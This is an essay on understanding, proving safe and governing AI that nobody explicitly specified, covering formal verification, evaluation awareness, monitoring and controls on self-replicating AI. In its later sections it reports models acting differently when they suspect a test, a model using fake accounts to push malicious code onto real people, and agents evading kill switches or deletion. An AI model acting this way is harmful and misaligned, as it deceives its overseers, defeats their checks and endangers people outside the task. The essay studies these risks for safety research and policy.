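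Dyson's second argument, that a nervous system has no algorithm for anyone to find, still holds. Hillis agreed that whether a system stores its algorithm separately or builds it into its structure is a different issue. Rodney Brooks also thought that organization mattered more than whether a machine was analog or digital. Today's trained networks support this view. They run on digital chips, and engineers wrote the code that multiplies the weights, but none of that code specifies what the network should do when someone asks for medical advice. Dyson was right that there would be no explicit program to find, but this resulted from training and did not require analog hardware.

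### Life as computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher whose team watched self-copying programs emerge from random code, also starts from life but embraces computation. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he claims that everything alive is a computer, though not a digital one. In the preface, he defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. Living things have to do this to stay alive, so he counts all of them as intelligent to some degree.

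Agüera y Arcas takes his argument that life computes from von Neumann. An organism that builds copies of itself needs a set of instructions and something that can carry them out. The instructions must describe how to build the part that carries them out, and the organism must also copy the instructions for its offspring. Von Neumann worked this out before biologists knew the structure of DNA, which holds the instructions, or knew that ribosomes follow them to build proteins. In *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness*, Agüera y Arcas adds that the part that carries out the instructions is a kind of universal computer that handles molecules instead of symbols.

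He also borrows Alan Turing's point that very different machines can compute the same function. Human cells, for example, can make the energy-carrying molecule ATP with or without oxygen, and the rest of the body can use the ATP either way. If intelligence is a function in this sense, it can run on silicon as well as in a brain. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that brains are literally computers.

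Agüera y Arcas and Dyson disagree less than it seems. Both think that cells compute with genes and that brains contain no explicit program. Dyson treats having a program as the defining feature of a digital computer, while Agüera y Arcas calls a system a computer if it turns inputs into useful outputs. Their substantive disagreement is over Dyson's expectation that machines would become truly intelligent only when they moved to continuous computing. Language models that reason on ordinary digital chips are evidence against that expectation.

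Agüera y Arcas's view does not make intelligent systems any easier to predict. His definition of intelligence covers both bacteria and chatbots, so an engineer can't use it to work out which chatbot will lie. Turing also proved that even simple, fully specified computers can be impossible to predict in general, so calling the brain a computer doesn't resolve Dyson's doubts about understanding and proof. Dyson based those doubts on what he called three laws of artificial intelligence.

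### Ashby's law and the thermostat

Dyson's first law is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. He attributes it to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. Taken literally, it would mean that people can never control anything more complex than themselves.

Ashby's law of requisite variety is about something else. Variety is the number of different states a thing can be in, or the logarithm of that number. Disturbances threaten to push some important quantity out of its proper range, and a regulator acts to keep it there. In the form given by Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, with variety measured in logarithms,

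*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*.

*V*(*E*) is the variety left in the outcome, *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) is the variety of the regulator's actions, and *K* is the variety that the system absorbs without any action by the regulator.

A room with a thermostat might lose heat at any of eight rates, depending on the weather, which makes three bits of variety. A heater with two settings has one bit, so if nothing else helps, at least two bits remain, and the room will end up at four or more different temperatures. But if the heater can switch on or off every six minutes, it has eleven possible average outputs over an hour, from always off to always on, which is more than enough to match eight rates of heat loss. Thick walls smooth out the temperature between switches, and this smoothing is part of *K*.

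The thermostat has to match only the disturbances that affect the temperature, not track each of the more than 10²⁷ molecules in the room's air. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn make a similar point about bacteria on their Principia Cybernetica page. A bacterium looking for food can do little more than move randomly at a higher or lower rate, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

A simple device can control one aspect of a very complex AI. If a company doesn't want an AI agent to spend more than $1,000, its payment system can reject larger payments, whatever the agent is thinking. The hard part is listing the disturbances that matter. The agent might make a hundred payments of $900, so the limit should apply to the total. Even then, it might sign a contract that commits the company to pay later. Dyson's first law is partly right, because the more ways an AI can find to cause a particular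 harm, the more responses its overseers need, unless they take away some of its options.

Thermostats also illustrate a limit of control by correcting errors. A thermostat responds to an open window only after the room has started to cool. This works because the temperature drops a little before it drops a lot. An overseer who corrects an AI's mistakes as they appear likewise relies on small mistakes coming before large ones, and would be too late if the first serious mistake were a disaster.

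### Whether a complex system is its own simplest description

Dyson's second law is that a complex system is by definition its own simplest description, so any attempt to describe its behavior formally makes things more complicated. He credits the idea to von Neumann, who said only that he had good reason to suspect this. Von Neumann was lecturing at the University of Illinois in 1949, and Arthur Burks later edited the lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

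Von Neumann's example was recognizing triangles. A triangle is easy to define as three straight lines that meet at three corners. But people also recognize triangles with curved sides, triangles made of only three dots, and triangles that are just a shaded area. Each addition makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny fraction of the shapes people can recognize. He thought that a complete description of this ability might be longer than a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain, which he estimated has about two billion switching elements.

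He believed that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel supported him. Burks couldn't work out which theorem he meant and wrote to Gödel, who thought it was probably his own result that nobody can define truth for a language within that language. Gödel said this shows that describing what a mechanism does may require more abstract concepts than describing how it is built. But the result doesn't show which description is longer, and the description of behavior might well be shorter.

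Gödel then suggested a case that fits von Neumann's idea better. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and its design fits on a page. But no general method can predict what it will do with every program, so a complete description of its behavior would have to list infinitely many cases. Gödel noted that this assumes a description is complete only if it lets us work out the answer in every case.

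The second law is therefore plausible for complete descriptions, but people rarely need those. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has thousands of weights, but "adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113" describes what it does almost perfectly. Even large networks are often not their own simplest descriptions. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed in 2015 that a small network can learn to imitate much of what a larger one does, and AI companies now use this technique routinely. But people can't read the small network either, so a shorter description isn't always easier to understand.

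### Understanding the parts and predicting the whole

Dyson's third and last law, which nobody has proved, holds that an intelligent system will be too complicated to understand.

It matters whether "understand" means knowing a system's parts or being able to predict what it does, because people can do either without the other. John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody can yet derive everything the worm does from it. Doctors knew that aspirin would bring down a fever for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

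Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But anyone can predict that it will make only legal moves and will beat them. The third law is probably true of large language models if it means that no person can follow every step in an intelligent system. People can often interpret individual neurons in these models, but hundreds of thousands can be active at a time. For many intelligent systems, including most colleagues and dogs, the law is false if it means that people can't predict the behavior that matters to them.

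This is only partly reassuring, because predictions about aspirin and dogs rest on long experience in similar conditions. People most want to know how an advanced AI would behave with much more power than it has had so far, which no one has observed. An AI that can recognize tests may also behave differently in them. In such cases, some knowledge of its internal workings would help a great deal, even if it fell far short of understanding every part.

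Dyson points out a loophole in his law: people can build something without understanding it. According to Agüera y Arcas, the physicist David Deutsch disagrees and holds that nobody will create truly creative AI without first having a theory of how general intelligence works. Agüera y Arcas wrote in 2025 that this view would become hard to defend once AI was clearly adding to human knowledge. AI systems have since found proofs that mathematicians had long sought, and their builders had no such theory, so Dyson was right on this point.

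### What Rice's theorem rules out

Dyson did not give a mathematical argument against provably good AI, but others have. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) bases part of its case on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) summarizes the theorem as saying that every non-trivial property of the behavior of computer programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

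The proof builds on Turing's discovery that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicted.

Now suppose that a company claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program is harmless, where "harmless" means that the program never sends out a password. Take any program *P* and write a new program *Q* that works as follows:

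1. *Q* runs *P* in isolation, so that *P* can't send anything.
2. If *P* ever stops, *Q* sends out a password.

*Q* is harmless if *P* runs forever and harmful if *P* stops. The company could therefore find out whether *P* stops by applying the checker to *Q*. It could do this for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for nearly any other definition of harm. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar construction to show that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

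Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. A student can prove that a program that reads a number *n* and prints *n* + 1 adds one. The theorem means only that no method can pick out all the programs that add one, since there are infinitely many and some do it in convoluted ways. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against reading the theorem as a claim about each particular function. A company can write one program together with a proof that it is safe, and refuse to run anything that lacks a proof, so it doesn't need to classify every possible program. This will exclude some safe programs, which makes the company's products less useful but no more dangerous.

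Many trained networks also fall outside Rice's theorem for the simpler reason that they always stop. A language model of fixed size takes a limited number of steps to produce each token, so in principle an engineer could test it on every input. In practice there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that runs indefinitely and can write and run its own programs is closer to the general case that Rice described.

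Engineers have proved things about small trained networks without trying every input. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons. For most of them, they proved that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network would never report the way as clear when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead. They also found an input on which one network broke a different requirement. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used an explanation of how the network worked could be much shorter. Understanding and proof may therefore advance together, but both are much harder for large models.

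### The case for provably safe AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hold nearly the opposite view to Dyson's. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that proof is the only route to advanced AI that people can be certain of controlling. They don't require people to understand the AI, which could be completely opaque as long as it had to supply a proof that each action it recommended was safe, and a simple, trustworthy program checked the proof before anything happened.

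This relies on checking an answer being easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could quickly check that 83 × 97 is right. The check is just as reliable if the answer came from a guess or from someone dishonest. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that even a superintelligent machine can't prove a false mathematical statement.

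David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a more general plan with three components in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification under the world model. The proof may give only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

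Such a guarantee is no better than the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster if the model is right, but the engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important. The total risk could then be slightly over 1 percent, and a better proof would hardly reduce it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts for this reason that provably safe AI is feasible. He says a proof that depends on present-day physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories.

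Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. In 2018 other researchers revealed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let a program infer secrets from processor timing. The seL4 proof was still correct, but it had never covered timing.

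The programme has made the most progress where the world model can be simple. The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to work on it, under Dalrymple's direction. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and on 27 percent of those in Lean, which requires more detailed proofs. The proof about seL4 took about 20 person-years, so automation could make verified software far more common. Nobody has produced a comparable proof that a large language model will behave well in the world.

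### Writing down "harm"

The safety specification may be an even bigger problem than the world model. GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which met the specification that the output should be in order. A programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. That completes the specification, because everyone knows what sorting is.

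Nobody has a complete definition of harm. A rule that an AI must never do anything that lowers a person's chance of surviving the year would forbid it from dispatching an ambulance, because the ambulance might hit someone on the way. An exception for actions that save more lives than they take would require a formal model of what would have happened otherwise, and would permit things that most people find appalling. Even with that exception, the rule would not cover harms that kill nobody, such as fraud.

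Narrower specifications are more realistic. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer will refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but not that it will never make anything dangerous, because that depends on sequences nobody has studied and on what people do with them. A collection of narrow guarantees can still be worth having, but an AI that is good at finding alternatives will look for whatever the guarantees don't cover if that would help it achieve its goal.

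### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the field that has most successfully combined opaque reasoning with strict proof. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which people or machines write proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules, without using any information about how the proof was found.

Language models can now write proofs in Lean, as they did for some of the programs in Bursuc and colleagues' test. The models guess and make mistakes rather than working by strict deduction, but Lean's kernel rejects whatever doesn't follow. Dyson is therefore wrong if he means that people must take on faith the work of a mind they don't understand. Mathematicians don't have to trust the model, and they can be more certain of a proof that the kernel has accepted than of many that people have checked by hand.

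They do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Leaving out the word "positive" would make it false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A reader can check a one-line statement like this in a minute. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes longer to check because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. It is still far shorter than the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

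For an agent's conduct, the statement to prove would be something like "this agent will not harm anyone", which nobody can write formally. A proof is a finished text, so the kernel can examine all of it before anyone uses it, whereas an agent's conduct depends on what other people and machines do next. A failed proof wastes only computer time, but an agent that had to learn what is harmful by trial and error in the world would do damage along the way.

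The method can work for conduct that takes place entirely inside a computer. Engineers could prove, for example, that an agent's programs never write to certain files or that a payment system never exceeds its limit, and these guarantees would hold whatever the agent wanted. They would still depend on the hardware behaving as the engineers had modeled it. In Thompson's evolved circuit, some cells affected the output although no connection led from them to it, so a proof based only on the wiring diagram could have wrongly ruled out their effect.

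## How to observe and govern AI that people did not specify

People have kept dogs for thousands of years without proof that any dog is safe, relying instead on watching how dogs behave and choosing which ones breed. People can use both methods on AI that nobody can prove safe, but an AI may notice that someone is watching it, and software is much easier to copy than a dog.

### Tinbergen's four questions

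*Machine Behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) called for a new science that would study AI partly as biologists study animals. Iyad Rahwan had wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He gathered 22 co-authors, including economists, anthropologists and evolutionary biologists. The paper based the field on four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen set out in 1963.

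Tinbergen's research on black-headed gulls illustrates the questions. After a chick hatches, a parent carries the broken eggshell away from the nest.

- **Mechanism:** What triggers the behavior, and how does the animal produce it? Tinbergen's team put various objects in nests to find out which features of a shell make a gull remove it.
- **Development:** How does an individual come to behave this way? A young gull might have to learn to remove shells, or it might do so the first time it breeds.
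- **Function:** How does the behavior help the animal survive and reproduce? Crows found more of the eggs that had a broken shell lying nearby.
- **Evolutionary history:** How did the behavior arise in the animal's ancestors? Kittiwakes are related gulls that nest on cliffs, where few predators can reach them, and they leave the shells where they are.

All four questions also apply to machines. *Concept 1*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the function of a machine's behavior as the consequences that make some machines more common than others. This covers both bred and wild AI, because either people or an open environment can do the selecting. Researchers still have to decide what counts as behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that some studies consider only a model's final output, while others include the steps that led to it.

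Early researchers of animal behavior made mistakes that are easy to repeat with AI. *Position* (2026) recounts how George Romanes tried to understand animals by imagining what he would do in their situation. C. Lloyd Morgan replied that nobody should attribute behavior to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Jacques Loeb went further and treated animals as little more than automatons. The primatologist Frans de Waal later warned against treating a lack of evidence for an ability as evidence that the animal lacks it.

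### A model that suspects a test

Suppose a model working as an assistant at a fictional company finds signs of fraud. Before acting, it writes that the situation looks staged and may be a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Romanes might have imagined himself growing suspicious, while Morgan would have asked whether the model was only repeating a phrase common in writing about AI.

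To study whether awareness of being tested affects a model's choices, Anthropic has an investigator review test transcripts with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

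Experiments can measure how a model's behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested. In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI models secretly broke rules less often when they reasoned that they were being tested. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a distinctive style only during tests. They then got it to write as it would for an ordinary user, even when the prompt indicated a test, by adding a pattern to its internal activity.

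Evaluation awareness could plausibly develop in at least two ways. Training text includes a great deal about AI testing, so models may learn to recognize tests from that text alone. Reinforcement learning could also strengthen evaluation awareness, because it often takes place in artificial settings where guessing what the grader rewards raises the score. Researchers could test the second explanation by comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

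Evaluation awareness could spread because developers are more likely to release and build on a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a safety test. The Avida organisms that stopped replicating during tests spread for a similar reason. But the awareness may be a by-product of a general skill at understanding situations. In that case, it would become more common even if it didn't affect which models developers kept.

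A biologist would investigate the evolutionary history by comparing relatives. The figure was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The later increase to 43 percent could reflect a change in training or greater ability, and four related models are too few to tell which. Comparisons with other companies' models would help, because those models learned from much of the same text but went through different training afterward.

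### Limits of watching

Biologists often watch birds from a hide so that the birds behave naturally, but AI testers have no equally reliable way to keep a model from noticing a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, but the testers could no longer assume that it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

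Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.5 percent of them, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

A model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving the code.

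In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behavior by a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence of alignment. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests.

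Monitoring models in ordinary use avoids some of these problems. Companies now commonly have one language model review another's actions, its written reasoning or both. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can plan harm without writing the plan down.

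Outside observers also depend on what companies let them see. Rahwan and colleagues expected the study of machine behavior to face legal and institutional constraints as well as technical ones. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

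Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. An argument that relies on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models become more capable.

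### Controlling reproduction

If watching an AI can't show that it is safe, people can still control how it multiplies. Müller and colleagues propose measures that target the conditions evolution needs. To limit copying, they would require a person to approve each deployment and any attempt by an AI to install itself on another machine. To control heredity, reviewers would check where changes to a model came from, including merged models and adapters, which are small sets of added weights that alter a model's behavior. To change what selection favors, developers would routinely test for deception and penalize it. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, also lists licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

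Roboticists had similar ideas earlier. *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012) considered keeping evolving machines in secure laboratories, but noted that isolation would defeat the purpose of machines meant to eat waste or work inside the human body. Such machines would need a kill switch, and they might evolve a way around it that their designers had not imagined. *Robot Evolution* (2021) proposed that robots reproduce only in central facilities, where people could count them, limit how many are made per day, test them before release and shut down production. This is fairly practical for robots because they need parts and an assembly line. Software can be copied onto any suitable computer, so the same rule would be much harder to enforce.

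Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of AI to antibiotics. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and attempts to suppress a wild AI could likewise favor variants that evade them. For this reason, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says central human control over AI reproduction needs to be "absolute and complete".

That standard may be stricter than necessary if control starts early. Suppose that each copy of a wild program makes three more, and defenders delete 80 percent of the new copies before they can copy themselves. Each copy then leaves 0.6 surviving copies on average, so the population shrinks. If it starts with 100 copies, it will make about 750 more before it dies out. If one new copy in 10,000 can evade the defenders, there is about a 7 percent chance that at least one such copy appears. A population that starts with a million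 copies would make about 7.5 million more, and around 750 of them could evade the defenders.

The same imperfect defense would therefore probably stop a small outbreak but fail against a large one. Using several different defenses would also help. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because another drug will probably still kill a bacterium that resists one. But the calculation may be too optimistic for advanced AI, because a program that could study the defenses and redesign itself wouldn't have to wait for a lucky variation.

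Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognize it and update their protection. Some viruses alter their own code, yet decades of this contest have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, fits his account. It infected millions of computers, and its makers released new versions as defenders responded. It was still on many machines years later, but it never caused a disaster.

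This history is reassuring about programs that depend on people to improve them, but feral AI that improved itself might adapt much faster than Conficker did. Boudry answers that people will have docile AIs to hunt it down. Those AIs would probably have the advantage of more computing power than a fugitive program could steal. But the defenders would have to know that their own AIs were docile, and the limits of testing make that hard to establish.

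### Tracing the descendants of an open model

An open model can gradually acquire the five properties that Rana and Singh would check for. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a coding model. Users download it, train adapters, merge it with other models and share the results. One user then connects a modified version to a cloud account and lets it work unsupervised.

| Property | The shared model | The unsupervised agent |
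|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | No, people copy it | Yes, if it can start new servers |
| Passes on changes | Yes, in weights and adapters | Yes, also in notes, tools and instructions |
| Varies | Yes, because users modify it | Yes, and it may modify itself |
| Faces selection | Yes, through downloads and test scores | Yes, also through earnings or avoiding deletion |
| Reaches outside resources | No | Yes |

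The shared model already has three of the five properties, but its lineage continues only as long as people choose to copy it. The agent could have all five with the same weights. A regulator who examined only the published model could therefore miss the most important step, when someone gives the model the means to copy itself.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering each system's instructions, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and settings. If an adapter turned out to contain a hidden fault, investigators could use the records to find every system that had inherited it.

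Records for open models are already patchy. In "Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem" (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg reconstructed family trees from about 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They found that as models passed from one user to another, documentation tended to get shorter and licenses more permissive, often in violation of the original terms. Mandatory records would help people who want to follow the rules, but someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards would have little reason to keep records.

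Rana and Singh also propose conditions for release. An agent should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It should run in an isolated environment, with independent records of its riskiest actions, and pass shutdown tests that its developers specified in advance. Each variant should carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke. Revocation could work for an agent that runs on a company's servers, or where cloud services refuse to run unsigned variants, but it can't erase copies people have already downloaded.

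### Laws and company policies

Rana and Singh think that many current rules, such as the EU's AI Act, are based mainly on a system's intended use and capabilities, and don't by themselves identify when it has become a population of agents open to selection. But the Act's preamble does include models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists a model's ability to replicate itself, improve itself or modify the environment it runs in.

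The rules are weaker for gradual change. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most modifications need far less, so thousands of users could together change a lineage a great deal without any of them reaching the threshold.

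A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. It also covers models a company uses only internally, which matters because an AI that helps design its successor may never be released. Some companies have their own thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement as a category of severe risk and treats autonomous replication as an area for further research. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

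These company policies mostly assess what a model can do, not whether it can start a lineage. In late 2025 AISI had no evidence that models were spontaneously trying to replicate, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite are mainly evidence that models can copy themselves. That ability is a better basis for a rule than spontaneous attempts, because a regulator who waited for attempts might face an already large population.

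### The cost of central control

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that people must plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The Declaration's wording is more moderate. It refers to "cost-effective measures", and complete central control over the copying of open models would have substantial costs.

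Letting only approved organizations hold copies of model weights would limit outside research. Cammarata studied neurons in Qwen, Jose and Stastny trained Llama to cheat, and the inneratom-ai group compared 23 models, all using weights that anyone could download. With the restriction, fewer outsiders could check what companies report about their models. METR's review illustrates how much outsiders without their own copies rely on what a company shows them. Ordinary users would also lose the option of running a model on their own computers, which lets a hospital, for example, avoid sending patient records to another company.

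Central control would also concentrate power in whoever decided which models could reproduce. If that authority approved only a few designs, a single undetected fault could affect nearly every user. The variety that Boudry expects from many breeders with different tastes would shrink.

Open release also has a serious drawback, because it cannot be undone. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If an open model had a dangerous fault, its maker could publish a better version but could not make anyone stop using the old one. This is a good reason to release the most capable models in stages, so that testers have time to find faults before the weights become public.

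For less capable models, restricting copying by programs, as both Boudry and Müller and colleagues want, seems better than restricting copying by people. Cloud companies could help by requiring an identified person to approve any new server on which an agent would run a copy of itself. This rule would hardly affect someone who downloads a model and modifies it at home. It would not cover private or hijacked computers, but it would make it harder for a small outbreak to become a large one.
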